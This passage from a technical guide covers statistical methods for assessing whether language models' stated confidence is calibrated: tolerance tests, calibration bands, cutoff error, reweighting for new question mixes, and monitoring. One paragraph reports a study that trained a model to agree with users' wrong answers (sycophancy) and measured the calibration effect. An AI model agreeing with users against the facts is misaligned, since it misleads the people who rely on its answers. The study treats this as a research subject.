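Both methods can mislead her, because small samples raise some models' ECE more than others'. A permutation test on 200 answers in ten bins would usually find a significant difference in ECE between the two calibrated models described earlier, one always 97% sure and the other always 50% sure. The models do differ, but in confidence rather than calibration. Comparing debiased estimates largely avoids this problem.

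Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, used both methods to find out whether sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, makes a model's confidence less reliable. Sahoo compared three versions of Qwen3-8B: the original, one trained further on trivia questions with correct answers, and one trained with rewards for agreeing with wrong answers. All three answered the same 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of school and professional subjects.

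| Version | ECE | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.097 | 0.075 to 0.126 |
| Trivia training | 0.099 | 0.081 to 0.130 |
| Sycophancy training | 0.103 | 0.082 to 0.135 |

The permutation test gave p = 0.38 for the sycophantic version against the original, and p = 0.41 against the version trained on trivia. Sahoo acknowledges that the effect is not significant but describes it as a consistent decline in calibration, and the "collapse" in the title refers only to where he thinks the trend might lead. The data neither show a trend nor rule one out. Judging by the widths of the intervals, the study was likely to detect an increase only if it was at least 2 to 5 points, depending on how strongly the versions' errors were correlated. There was also only one training run of each kind, so even a clear difference might have come from luck in training.

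Sahoo then recalibrated all three versions and measured their ECE on 800 questions. He sees lasting damage in the sycophantic version's score of 0.042, compared with 0.037 for the version trained on trivia. But a perfectly calibrated model would score about 0.04 with 800 questions and 11 bins, and the original version scored 0.060, worse than either.

Wang and colleagues could detect differences of about the same size because their comparison was much more closely paired. Their simple and split-sample measures of agreement used the same 50 answers to each question, so they shared almost all their noise. For Claude Opus 4.6 on the roughly 4,300 SimpleQA questions, the split-sample measure's ECE was 0.0074 lower than the simple measure's, with a paired bootstrap interval of 0.0067 to 0.0081.

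They made 15 such comparisons, for five models on three benchmarks, and the difference in ECE was clear in 11. The other four were all on PopQA, a benchmark about little-known people and things, where they used only the 466 questions that all five models had in common. For Claude, the difference there was 0.0078, slightly larger than on SimpleQA, but the interval ran from −0.0012 to 0.0121. Mean confidence differed clearly in all 15 comparisons. Binning adds noise to ECE, so an evaluator with a few hundred questions may learn more from comparing mean confidence or signed gaps.

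### Deciding whether to adopt a corrected score

A developer who has recalibrated a model's confidence makes a similar comparison between the original and corrected figures. Dey and colleagues propose a rule for deciding whether to adopt the correction. The rule limits the chance of adopting a correction that doesn't help.

For each question in a new graded sample, the developer calculates D, the change in squared error when the corrected confidence replaces the original, averaged over the answers to that question. A negative D is an improvement. If the correction never changes the confidence by more than δ, D can't be larger in size than B = δ(2 − δ). She then bets on improvement, starting with $1 and staking a fraction s on each question:

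final amount = product over all questions of (1 − s × D/B)

She does this for several values of s, which Dey and colleagues set at 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 90%, and averages the final amounts. She adopts the correction if she reaches $20. As in the skeptic's bets against a calibrated model, she has at most a 5% chance of reaching it if the correction doesn't lower the expected squared error. If she has several candidate corrections, she multiplies the $20 target by the number of candidates and adopts the one with the lowest average D among those whose bets reach the new target.

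Suppose a model always says 90%, is right 80% of the time, and the correction changes every figure to 80%. The developer will typically need about 470 questions to reach $20. Detecting the original miscalibration takes only about 86, because that means distinguishing 80% from 90%. But changing 90% to 80% lowers the expected squared error only if the true rate is below 85%, so the rule requires her to distinguish 80% from 85%. A conventional one-sided test would need about 340 questions to do that. The betting rule needs more because its 5% limit holds exactly at any sample size, without assuming that averages follow a normal distribution. She should fix the number of questions in advance, because the guarantee does not cover a sample size chosen after looking at the results.

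Dey and colleagues replayed the decision 47,400 times on stored model outputs. Their rule adopted a helpful change in 43% of the replays, compared with 15% for an older method with a similar guarantee, and neither adopted a change that made matters worse on separate test questions. Most of the adopted changes were new predictors that used extra information about the question and answer, so the results are weaker evidence of how often the rule would approve a simple adjustment of the confidence figures.

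A lower squared error also doesn't guarantee better decisions. In one of their tests, a user accepts answers with at least 90% confidence and reviews the rest. Recalibration lowered a Qwen model's highest confidence from 0.900015 to 0.899516, so the share of answers the user would accept fell from 73% to zero. A developer whose users rely on such a cutoff should check how a correction affects the accepted answers before adopting it.

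## Showing that the miscalibration is small enough

A test of perfect calibration can't show that a model's confidence is calibrated well enough. *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* (2022) points out that failing to reject a null hypothesis does not establish it. And according to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), a big enough sample of real data will inevitably lead the test to reject perfect calibration.

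A tolerance test avoids both problems by swapping the hypotheses. The evaluator first decides on the largest miscalibration she will accept. Her null hypothesis is that the model's miscalibration is at least that large, and the model passes only if she can reject that hypothesis from the data.

### A tolerance of five points

Suppose a model gives every answer 90% confidence, and the evaluator accepts a gap of less than 5 percentage points between confidence and true accuracy. She tests two hypotheses, each at the 5% level: that the true accuracy is 85% or lower, and that it is 95% or higher. The model passes if she rejects both. She can run both tests at once by computing a 90% confidence interval for the accuracy and checking that it lies between 85% and 95%.

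She uses a 90% interval because it leaves out 5% at each end. The true rate can't be too low and too high at once, so a model with an unacceptable error passes in only about 5% of samples.

With 8,800 of 10,000 answers correct, the interval runs from 87.5% to 88.5%. The model fails the test of exact calibration but passes the tolerance test. With 88 of 100 correct, the interval runs from about 83% to 93%. The evaluator can't reject exact calibration, but she also hasn't shown that the error is acceptable.

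The tolerance test combines the two ways of judging calibration. Its limit is an error size that a user can understand, and it allows for chance as any other statistical test does. An evaluator who runs both tests can get four results:

| Test of exact calibration | Tolerance test | Example, with 90% interval | What she can say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not reject | Passes | 895 of 1,000 (88% to 91%) | Any miscalibration is below 5 points, and the data show no clear sign of one |
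| Rejects | Passes | 8,800 of 10,000 (87.5% to 88.5%) | The model is miscalibrated, but by less than 5 points |
| Does not reject | Does not pass | 88 of 100 (83% to 93%) | The data are too few to decide |
| Rejects | Does not pass | 860 of 1,000 (84% to 88%) | The model is miscalibrated, possibly by more than 5 points |

Failing the tolerance test doesn't prove that the error is too large. To prove that, the whole interval must lie outside the tolerance. With 800 of 1,000 correct, for example, the interval would run from 78% to 82%, entirely outside the tolerance.

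Under this test, a developer no longer benefits from collecting little evidence. The model with seven of ten correct, which passed the test of exact calibration, fails this one because its interval runs from 39% to 91%. A perfectly calibrated model needs about 310 answers for an 80% chance of passing. A model that is right 88% of the time needs about 730, and one that is right 86% of the time needs about 7,400 because its error is so close to the limit.

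If the model uses several confidence levels, the evaluator can require it to pass at every level. She doesn't have to lower the significance level, although she would for tests of exact calibration. If the error is too large at even one level, the model has at most about a 5% chance of passing there, so its chance of passing overall is no higher. But a calibrated model is also more likely to fail, since bad luck at any level is enough.

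### Who has the burden of proof

Some tests allow a tolerance but still presume that the model is calibrated well enough unless the data show otherwise. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2026) covers forecasts that give a range, such as for tomorrow's temperature or a robot's position. Ranges meant to contain 90% of outcomes should contain about 90%. Valentin suggests a tolerance of 1 to 5 percentage points and, for safety-critical systems, a one-sided test that rejects only ranges that are too narrow.

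Valentin describes this as equivalence testing, the usual name for tolerance tests. But the null hypothesis here is that the forecaster is within the tolerance, so a small sample again favors the forecaster. One version checks all levels at once and, with 100 forecasts, allows about 12 points for chance on top of the tolerance. With a 5-point tolerance, ranges meant to contain 90% of outcomes could contain only 73% and still pass. If the forecaster had to be shown to be within the tolerance, the ranges would have to contain about 97%. Valentin's rule limits the risk of rejecting an adequate forecaster, but approving an inadequate one is surely the greater worry in a safety case.

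A one-sided test is useful with either null hypothesis. An evaluator who worries only about overconfidence can ignore the upper limit of 95% and check that the interval stays above 85%. However, a model that gives every answer 60% confidence and is right 90% of the time would easily pass a one-sided test, although its confidence is far too low and doesn't help anyone find its mistakes. Valentin acknowledges a similar drawback, that a forecaster can always pass by widening its ranges until they are of little use.

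Lee and colleagues also extend T-Cal, their test for smooth calibration curves, to a null hypothesis that allows a small error. The allowed error shrinks as the sample grows, so with a large enough sample the test will still reject a model with a fixed, harmless error.

### Confidence intervals for calibration error

For a model with many confidence levels, the evaluator may prefer to set a limit on a single overall error. She then needs a confidence interval for that error, but the usual methods for computing the interval fail when the error is close to zero.

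Sun and colleagues work with the squared calibration error. They estimate it by multiplying the differences between mark and confidence for pairs of answers:

T = sum over bins of (n_b/n) × average of (Y_i − P_i)(Y_j − P_j) over pairs of different answers in the bin

If the model is calibrated, T averages zero and fluctuates much less by chance than if the model is miscalibrated. For example, with 10,000 answers at 90% confidence, all in one bin, T typically fluctuates by about 0.000013 if the model is calibrated. If the model is right 85% of the time, T fluctuates by about 0.00036 around its true value of 0.0025, almost 30 times as much. Quadrupling the number of answers divides the calibrated model's fluctuation by four but only halves the miscalibrated model's.

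This is because T is roughly a squared gap. A small chance error e changes a true gap g to g + e, which changes the square by 2ge + e². If g is zero, the square changes only by the tiny e².

The evaluator doesn't know in advance whether the model is calibrated, so Sun and colleagues compute the interval with the formula for miscalibrated models. They adjust it to exclude negative values and use the formula for calibrated models to decide whether to include zero.

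Many researchers use the bootstrap instead, drawing new samples from their data with replacement. In simulations with 1,000 cases each, Sun and colleagues found that when the true calibration error was small, 90% bootstrap intervals contained it much less than 90% of the time.

Repeated answers explain at least part of this failure. A bootstrap sample usually contains some answers more than once, and T treats two copies of one answer as a pair of different answers. The product for such a pair is a square, which is never negative, so the bootstrap estimates are too high on average. Two other general-purpose methods gave valid intervals, but they were much wider than Sun and colleagues' intervals.

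The choice of method changed the result for a model that predicts Alzheimer's disease. The estimated error was 4.5%. The bootstrap interval ran from 3.0% to 11.3%, which suggests that the model is miscalibrated, while Sun and colleagues' interval ran from 0 to 8.3%. They write that their method "suggests the opposite", but an interval that includes zero doesn't show that the model is calibrated. Their interval also includes an error of 8%, which could matter a great deal to a patient.

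The upper end of the interval is what matters for a tolerance test. Sun and colleagues also report intervals for three image classifiers after temperature scaling, a recalibration method that divides a network's raw scores by a single fitted number. With a limit of 3 points, their results happen to include all four outcomes:

| Model | Interval for the error | Exact calibration | 3-point limit |
|---|---|---|---|
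| DenseNet40 | 0 to 2.3% | Not rejected | Passes |
| ResNet110 | just above 0 to 2.9% | Rejected | Passes |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1.8% to 3.6% | Rejected | Does not pass |
| Alzheimer's model | 0 to 8.3% | Not rejected | Does not pass |

These are root-mean-square errors, which are never smaller than the ECE, so a model that passes is also within the limit for ECE. The method assumes a smooth calibration curve and confidence figures spread over the whole range. If a language model outputs only a few round confidence figures, a separate interval for each figure is more suitable.

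### Bands around the whole calibration curve

An overall error doesn't show where the model is miscalibrated. *Honest calibration assessment for binary outcome predictions* (Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues, 2022) gives a method for constructing a calibration band, which consists of upper and lower limits that contain the entire calibration curve with at least 95% probability. The method assumes only that more confident answers are at least as likely to be right as less confident ones.

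If we assume that a model's true accuracy never falls as its confidence rises, we can use answers at one confidence level to learn about others. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers with confidence between 80% and 90%, and 850 are right. Its true accuracy at 80% confidence can't be much higher than 85%. If it were, every answer in the group would have had at least that chance of being right, and more than 850 would probably have been right. By the same reasoning, its true accuracy at 90% confidence can't be much lower than 85%.

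They construct the band in three steps.

1. They sort the answers by confidence and take every unbroken run of confidence values, from single values to the whole range.
2. For each run, they count the correct answers and compute exact binomial limits. The upper limit applies to the lowest confidence in the run and everything below it, and the lower limit to the highest confidence in the run and everything above it.
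3. At each confidence level, the top of the band is the lowest upper limit that applies there, and the bottom is the highest lower limit.

With N different confidence values, there are N(N + 1) limits, and all of them have to hold at once. The 5% risk of error is therefore split equally among them, leaving 5%/(N(N + 1)) for each. For a run with 900 of 1,000 answers correct, an ordinary 95% interval is about 88% to 92%. The band's limits are about 87% to 93% if the model uses five confidence values, and about 83% to 95% if it uses 10,000. Rounding confidence to three decimals reduces this widening.

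The bands are wider than they need to be. In simulations with curves that never fell, the true rate at a typical confidence level was inside the 95% band more than 99.8% of the time. *Calibration Bands for Mean Estimates within the Exponential Dispersion Family* (Delong, Gatti and Wüthrich, 2025) extends the method to other kinds of data, such as insurance claims. In one of its examples, the band was almost the same width at 50% confidence as at 99%. Dimitriadis and colleagues say a usefully narrow band takes at least 5,000 observations, which is more than most language model evaluations have.

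The assumption that the curve never falls is reasonable for most models but not certain. In the earlier example of 200 answers, accuracy fell from 90% to 85% in the most confident group, though that could have been chance. If the true curve does fall, the upper limit may end up below the lower one, which shows that the assumption is wrong. This check needs a lot of data. With a simulated curve that fell by 27 points in the middle of its range, it detected the fall in 14% of samples of 1,024 observations and 81% of samples of 2,048.

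### Three models of low birth weight

Dimitriadis and colleagues used data on 3.9 million US births in 2017 to predict whether a baby would weigh less than 2,500 grams, which 8.1% of the babies did. They fitted three regression models with the same risk factors, including the mother's age and smoking, and set aside 1 million births for testing. The first model sorted the length of pregnancy into four categories, and the second treated it as a continuous number. The third used a different formula to turn risk factors into a probability.

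The Hosmer–Lemeshow test rejected all three models with p-values of practically zero. A researcher couldn't tell from these p-values alone whether any of the models was good enough to use.

The first model's band included the diagonal everywhere. Where this model predicted a 5% risk, the true risk was between 4.6% and 6.7%. The second model was miscalibrated for predictions above 20%. The limits of its band also crossed for predictions between 0.1% and 2.7%, so its curve was not rising there. The third model was miscalibrated for predictions below 10%, which probably matter most to doctors.

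The first model's two results are compatible. The model is probably not perfectly calibrated, as the more sensitive Hosmer–Lemeshow test indicates, but the band shows that the error is limited. Dimitriadis and colleagues call the model remarkably well calibrated at low risks, but whether it is good enough depends on the tolerance. At a predicted risk of 5%, the true risk could still be a third higher, so the model would fail with a tolerance of 1 percentage point, though it would pass with a tolerance of 2.

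To use a band for a tolerance test, the evaluator draws one line above the diagonal and one below it, each at the largest distance she will tolerate. The model passes if the band stays between the lines over the whole range she cares about. In Delong and colleagues' version, the null hypothesis is that the error exceeds the limit practically everywhere, so they reject it, and the model passes, if the band is between the lines on any part of the range. A model that is badly overconfident at 99% confidence could pass their test because it is accurate around 80%.

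Dimitriadis, Henzi and Puke's free software, *calibrationbands*, computes these bands. In an example with 10,000 simulated forecasts, it lists the ranges where the model is miscalibrated, mainly from 4% to 30% and from 69% to 95%.

### Which measures can be certified and acted on

Before setting a limit, the evaluator has to choose an error measure that is both testable and actionable, two terms from Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* A measure is testable if a finite sample can show, without assumptions about the model or the population, that the error is small. It is actionable if a small error guarantees that people who act on the model's confidence make nearly the best decisions that confidence allows.

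ECE is actionable but generally not testable. If confidence can take any value, the calibration curve might zigzag between neighboring values too finely to detect from any sample, as in the earlier example with a million tiny strips. Rossellini and colleagues prove that a procedure can guarantee a low ECE for every population only if the models it produces mostly use a limited number of confidence values. A chatbot's confidence meets this condition if it is stated in whole percentages, but usually not if it is taken from token probabilities.

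Distance from calibration, the smallest average change in confidence that would make the model calibrated, has the opposite problem: it can be small even when the miscalibration matters. Suppose a model is right on 75% of questions, and gives 74.9% confidence when it is right and 75.1% when it is wrong. Its distance from calibration is at most 0.001, because changing every confidence to 75% would make it calibrated. But a user who accepts only answers with at least 75% confidence would accept every wrong answer and reject every right one. The earlier argument that such small differences don't matter holds for someone who reads rounded percentages, but not for software with a sharp cutoff.

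Rossellini and colleagues propose a measure with both properties, the cutoff calibration error:

cutoff error = largest value, over all ranges of confidence, of |average of (Y − P), counting answers outside the range as zero|

The evaluator can estimate the cutoff error with the Kuiper statistic from the cumulative tests. In the 75% example, the cutoff error is about 0.19, so it detects the problem.

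The measure is promising, but evaluators need a tighter mathematical guarantee before they can use it to certify models with ordinary amounts of data. Rossellini and colleagues prove that, for n answers, the estimate is within about 22.4/√n of the true value with 95% probability. With 10,000 answers that is 0.22, and certifying an error below 0.05 would take more than 200,000 answers. Actual chance errors are much smaller. For a calibrated model with 10,000 answers and confidence figures spread finely around 80%, the estimate exceeds 0.01 only about 5% of the time.

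An evaluator who wants to certify ECE itself can assume that the calibration curve's rises and falls add up to no more than a known amount. *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2025) derives an upper limit on ECE under this assumption. A curve that never falls satisfies the assumption because it can rise by at most 100 percentage points.

This limit also requires a lot of data. It is the sum of an estimated error and several allowances for uncertainty, including one for generalizing from the sample to the whole population. If the curve is estimated from 5,000 answers and rises from near 0 to near 100%, that allowance alone is about 7 points.

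Ciosek and colleagues also offer a method that needs no assumption about the original model. The developer adds a little random noise to each confidence figure, which smooths out any fine zigzags in the calibration curve and limits its steepness to a known maximum. In their tests, this hardly affected the classifiers' performance. The method certifies only the altered figures, so the developer has to show users those instead of the originals.

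### Setting the limit from the cost of mistakes

The guarantee for ECE also gives the evaluator a way to choose a tolerance. Suppose a user either accepts an answer or sends it for review. Let A be the cost of accepting a wrong answer and B the cost of reviewing a right one. She should accept an answer if its chance of being right is above A/(A + B). Rossellini and colleagues prove a result that, in these terms, says

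extra cost per question ≤ (A + B) × ECE

The extra cost is the difference in cost between applying the cutoff directly to the stated confidence and making the best possible use of that confidence. If the user can tolerate an extra cost of L per question, the limit for ECE is therefore L/(A + B). The corresponding limit for the cutoff error is half as large. It guarantees a little less, because the comparison is only with rules that accept every answer above some level of confidence, but most people would consider only rules of that kind.

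Suppose a law firm loses $45 when it accepts a wrong answer and $5 when it reviews a right one. It should accept answers with more than a 90% chance of being right. If it can bear an extra cost of $1 per question, its limit for ECE is 1/(45 + 5), or 2 percentage points.

The model with 90% confidence and 88% accuracy is exactly at this limit. Accepting its answers costs the firm 12% of $45, or $5.40 per question on average, while reviewing them all would cost 88% of $5, or $4.40. The model passed easily with a tolerance of 5 points, but an error that large could cost this firm $2.50 per question. It doesn't pass with the 2-point limit, because its interval extends down to 87.5%.

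The same error could be harmless to a user for whom an answer is worth accepting if it is at least 70% likely to be right. That user should accept these answers whether 90% or 88% of them are right.

A fixed limit in percentage points also works poorly at very high confidence. At 90% confidence, 5 points of overconfidence means 1.5 times as many mistakes as the stated confidence implies, but at 99% it means six times as many. Where mistakes have serious consequences, the evaluator could limit this ratio instead, for example to 1.5. At 99% confidence, that would allow half a point of overconfidence.

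An overall limit can also miss a serious error at a confidence level the model rarely uses. If a model gives 99% confidence on one answer in twenty and is right on only 60% of those, the error adds only about 0.02 to its ECE. An evaluator who knows that users rely on the 99% answers should set a separate limit for them.

### The objection that any limit is arbitrary

Critics can object that a tolerance test only moves the arbitrary choice to the limit, such as 5 points rather than 4. A developer could choose a generous limit and announce that the model passed. With 88 of 100 correct, for example, the model fails with a limit of 5 points but passes with a limit of 8.

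The objection is partly right. The consequences of miscalibration are often uncertain and vary widely among a chatbot's users, so no single limit suits all of them. But testing for perfect calibration also sets a limit, of zero, which hardly anyone needs. The size of error that the test detects then depends on how many answers someone happened to grade. Readers who know the consequences can at least criticize a stated limit as too loose.

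The evaluator should set the tolerance for miscalibration before seeing the results and explain the choice. She can also report the smallest tolerance at which the model would have passed, so that readers can apply their own. For answers the model gives with 90% confidence, this is about 51 percentage points if seven of ten are correct, 7 points if 88 of 100 are, and 2.5 points if 8,800 of 10,000 are.

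## Using the result on new kinds of question

The same model can be calibrated on the questions an evaluator tested and badly overconfident on the ones its users ask. Dey and colleagues illustrate this with a model that gives every answer 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time. Its wrong answers all confuse minutes with hours. The ECE is zero, and a test that uses only confidence figures and marks has no miscalibration to detect, even though anyone who read the questions could predict every mistake.

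Suppose the model always fails when it has to convert minutes to hours, and a delivery company starts using it for scheduling. If half of the company's questions need such a conversion, the model's confidence is still 80% but its accuracy is only 50%, so it is overconfident by 30 points.

### Changes in the mix and changes in the success rate

As with the geography and chemistry questions earlier, accuracy at any confidence level is the sum of w × m over all types of question, where w is a type's share of the answers and m is the model's success rate on it. If the shares in use are w′ and the success rates are m′, then

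change in accuracy = sum of (w′ − w) × m + sum of w′ × (m′ − m)

The part with w′ − w comes from the new mix of questions, and the part with m′ − m comes from the model doing better or worse on the same type of question. For the delivery company, the whole loss of 30 points comes from the mix. If an update to the model also lowered its success rate on all other questions from 100% to 90%, accuracy would fall another 5 points, to 45%, because of the lower success rate.

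An evaluator who recorded the type of each question can calculate the effect of a new mix of types from her existing results, but she has to grade new answers to discover a change in the success rate.

The weights are each question type's share of the answers at a given confidence level, so a new mix of types can harm calibration only if the model gives the same confidence to types on which its accuracy differs. A model that is calibrated on each type separately stays calibrated under any mix of those types.

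### Measurements on images, languages and outdated facts

The best-known early evidence comes from *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019). The researchers recalibrated image classifiers on ordinary pictures by temperature scaling, then tested them on pictures distorted in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures, the recalibrated classifier had a median ECE of 0.049 across the distorted sets, but a quarter of the sets had an ECE of 0.18 or more. Recalibration still helped, since the median without it was 0.127. On a model that predicts clicks on advertisements, however, it raised the median ECE from 0.097 to 0.113 when the researchers scrambled some of the inputs. Averaging the predictions of ten separately trained networks worked best on the distorted pictures.

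These were small classifiers tested on artificially distorted inputs, so the figures are weak evidence of how large the problem is in language models. More recent studies measure it there directly.

In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 25 open-weight models that choose among fixed options and report a probability for each. They asked the same questions in English and 13 other languages, so the mix of questions did not change and any loss had to come from the success rate. Outside English, accuracy fell by 3.5 points on average, but confidence fell by only 1.8. In Tamil, accuracy fell by 7.8 points and confidence by 5.0.

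Many applications accept an answer only if its confidence is above a cutoff. Du and colleagues chose each model's cutoff so that accepted answers were 95% accurate in English. With the same cutoff, accepted answers in Tamil were 90% accurate, so the error rate doubled. On reasoning questions, however, confidence and accuracy both fell by 1.4 points, and the models were about as well calibrated as in English.

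One possible cause is instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found that tuning a model on widely used languages can make it much more confident, but hardly more accurate, in languages with little training text.

How an evaluator translates her test also matters. Accuracy fell by 4.1 points on questions translated by people, but by only 0.6 points on questions translated by a language model. The two sets contained different questions, so Du and colleagues also compared human and machine translations of the same questions. The models scored higher on the machine translations in all 23 comparisons. An evaluator who has an AI model translate her English questions will therefore probably underestimate how much accuracy falls.

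Translation also leaves out the questions that speakers of another language would ask. *Beyond Calibration* (Kale, 2026) tested models on trivia questions in English, the same questions in Marathi, and 201 new questions that Marathi speakers wrote from local news. The table gives the ECE of the confidence each model stated after answering.

| Model | English trivia | Same trivia in Marathi | Local questions in Marathi |
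|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.194 | 0.189 | 0.287 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.077 | 0.122 | 0.255 |

A calibrated model would score about 0.07 on 201 questions with ten bins, so chance can't explain the last column. Kale warns that the local questions differ from the trivia in other ways, and they were also graded differently, with credit for partly correct answers. The comparison shows that a good result on translated trivia doesn't carry over to local questions, but not why.

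The same study found large differences between subjects. Claude's ECE was 0.077 on English trivia and 0.472 on logic puzzles. But Kale limited replies to 450 tokens, which may have cut off some of the longer solutions and added to the error on logic puzzles.

Time can make a model overconfident even if the questions stay the same. Suppose a model answers questions about who holds various public offices with 90% accuracy and 90% confidence. If a tenth of the offices change hands within a year, its accuracy falls to about 81% while its confidence stays the same. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this in six older open-weight models, using questions about heads of government, coaches, chairs and owners. Standard uncertainty measures were almost useless for telling outdated facts from current ones, with an AUC between 0.49 and 0.57, where 0.5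 is chance. A probe trained for this purpose on the models' internal activity reached 0.83 to 0.95. So the models had some information about which facts were likely to have changed, but their uncertainty did not reflect it.

### Looking for errors that confidence figures hide

The simplest check is to measure the signed gap separately for each type of question, but this takes a lot of grading. To test 20 subjects for 5 points of overconfidence when the model states 90% confidence, with a stricter significance level to allow for 20 tests, the evaluator needs about 580 answers per subject, or roughly 11,700 in all.

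A feature test, which is a version of the kernel test, pools the evidence instead. The kernel test averages products of Y − P over pairs of answers. In the minutes-and-hours example, Y − P is −0.8 for a conversion question and +0.2 for any other. The product is 0.64 for two conversion questions, 0.04 for two others and −0.16 for one of each. If all pairs count equally, the products average exactly zero, because a fifth of the questions are conversions. If the test counts only pairs of the same type and treats the rest as zero, the average is about 0.05 and the error becomes visible.

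Dey and colleagues measured the difference in a simulation. Their model used two confidence levels, 35% and 65%, and at each level the questions came from two equally common subgroups. The model was underconfident by 5 points in one subgroup and overconfident by 5 in the other, so overall it was calibrated at both levels. The table shows how often each test rejected calibration at the 5% significance level.

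| Questions | Test using confidence and subgroup | Test using confidence only |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13% | 5% |
| 500 | 44% | 5% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 6% |

The confidence-only test gave the right result here, since the model was calibrated in the ordinary sense. When the researchers distorted the confidence figures and removed the subgroup errors, the confidence-only test performed better. With 500 questions, it rejected calibration 68% of the time, compared with 56% for the feature test, whose statistical power is spread over more possible errors.

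They then audited real models whose confidence they had already corrected. Approximate feature tests found remaining errors in all 30 overlapping combinations of model, data and settings, while confidence-only tests found them in 7. More cautious tests, with guarantees that hold at any sample size, found none, so the samples were too small to reach a conclusion by that stricter standard.

One of these audits found a group of errors that nobody had been looking for. A small Qwen model had given 510 long answers to math problems with an average confidence of 92%, but only about 1% were right. The researchers inspected 20 long answers, and all of them had hit the 1,024-token limit before reaching a result. A developer can catch nearly all such answers by checking their length, which is a far better remedy than adjusting the model's confidence.

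A model that passes a feature test may still have serious errors, because the test covers only the features someone chose. If conversion questions were equally common in physics, cooking and travel, a test that used the subject would miss errors on them. The sample may also be too small. In the simulation, a model with 5-point errors passed 87% of the time when the test had 100 questions.

To show that the errors are small, the evaluator has to reverse the hypotheses, as in a tolerance test. Dey and colleagues derive an upper limit on the error that she can use for this, but it is very conservative. In their simulation's setting, she would need at least 19,000 questions to rule out 5-point errors in all four combinations of confidence and subgroup, even if the sample showed no error.

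### Reweighting the test results

An evaluator who knows the new mix of questions can often reuse her old results. She weights each answer by its question type's share of the new population divided by that type's share of the test.

Suppose she graded 1,000 answers from the minutes-and-hours model, 200 of them to conversion questions. To represent a company where half the questions are conversions, she gives each of those 200 a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and each of the other 800 a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. The weighted accuracy is 800 × 0.625/1,000 = 50%, so she finds the 30-point gap without grading any more answers.

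Reweighting makes the result less precise because a small group of answers now counts for a lot. The usual measure of the loss is

effective number of answers = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

Here the effective sample size is 1,000²/(200 × 2.5² + 800 × 0.625²) = 640, so the weighted result is about as precise as one from 640 unweighted answers, if chance affects both types equally.

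The loss is often much larger in practice. When an evaluator has no list of types, she can train a classifier to tell old questions from new ones and derive the weights from its output. Dey and colleagues did this with 500 graded questions from each old population. The effective number of answers was about 200 when they moved from easier to harder math problems. When they moved from school word problems to competition math, it was 46 for a Llama model and 27 for a Qwen model. Between general knowledge and science, it was 25 for Llama and 8 for Qwen. With eight effective answers, chance typically shifts a measured accuracy of 80% by 14 points, so the result is almost useless.

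The effective number was so low because the old and new questions hardly overlapped, and the classifier could tell them apart almost perfectly. Setting a minimum and a maximum for the weights raised it from 8 to 43, but only by making many tiny weights equal, which doesn't make the old questions more like the new ones. If the new population includes a type of question that the test did not, weighting can't supply the missing answers.

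Reweighting also fails when the success rate on the same questions changes. Du and colleagues asked the same questions in Tamil as in English, so every weight would be 1 and the evaluator would still expect 95% accuracy above the cutoff instead of 90%. Reweighting also fails if she did not record the feature that matters. For example, weighting by subject would not help the delivery company if conversion questions occurred in every subject.

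### Correcting confidence without new grades

Dey and colleagues propose a way to correct a model's confidence for a new population without grading any answers from it. They train a probe on graded answers from the old population to predict, mainly from the model's internal activity, whether an answer is right. They then run it on ungraded answers from the new population and fit a curve that converts each confidence figure into the probe's average prediction at that figure. They require the curve never to fall, so a more confident answer never gets a lower corrected figure than a less confident one.

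They tested this on two small models and the three changes of population described above, with 500 graded old questions and 500 ungraded new ones. The squared error was 4.9% to 16.4% lower than with a curve fitted to grades from the old population.

In another test with harder math problems, the method clearly improved a confidence score for the Llama model but did slightly worse than the old curve for the Qwen model. For Llama, it also raised the error on prealgebra, one of the easier subjects. The researchers then changed only how the problems were presented, by renaming things, reordering facts or adding irrelevant details. None of the six comparisons favored the method, and it did clearly worse in four.

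The method depends on the probe's errors averaging out at each confidence level in the new population. In a simulation with three equally accurate probes, two had errors that canceled and produced nearly ideal curves. The third was 8 points too high everywhere, and so was its curve, no matter how many ungraded questions the researchers added. The method reduces the grading needed to fit the correction, but an evaluator still has to grade some new answers to check it, because she can't otherwise tell whether her probe's errors cancel.

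No curve of this kind can add information that the confidence figures lack. For the delivery company, the best correction changes every 80% to 50%. This lowers the squared error from 0.34 to 0.25 and makes the model calibrated again, but the company still can't tell which half of the answers are wrong. A predictor that recognized conversion questions would have no error. The probe's own predictions, used directly, had lower error than the curve in all six main tests. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) reports that on much harder biomedical questions, confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance, which left almost no information for a curve to use.

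A lower squared error did not always lead to better decisions either. Dey and colleagues considered a user who accepts answers above a cutoff and pays a fixed cost to review the rest. She can use her graded answers to correct the confidence figures and adjust the cutoff, or choose a cutoff on the original figures directly. Choosing directly had the lower average cost in 23 of 24 settings. Dey and colleagues had already recalibrated the figures once, so correcting them again could bring little gain. But the result also makes sense in general, because a correction curve that never falls can't change the order of the answers, so any cutoff on the corrected figures corresponds to one on the original figures.

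Grading a few hundred new answers may be simpler. When Du and colleagues chose a separate cutoff for each language from 50 graded questions, the accepted answers were 93.7% accurate on average, rising to 94.9% with 500 questions. However, only 60% of answers in Tamil were above a cutoff that restored 95% accuracy, compared with 85% in English. Reusing a temperature correction fitted on English overcorrected, leaving the models underconfident by 2.1 points.

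### Monitoring a model in use

Questions, facts and models all change after release, so someone has to keep checking the model's calibration. Ungraded data can show a new mix of topics or a change in how often the model gives 90% confidence, but detecting a change in the success rate requires graded answers. The answers to grade should come from a random sample of real use, not from user complaints.

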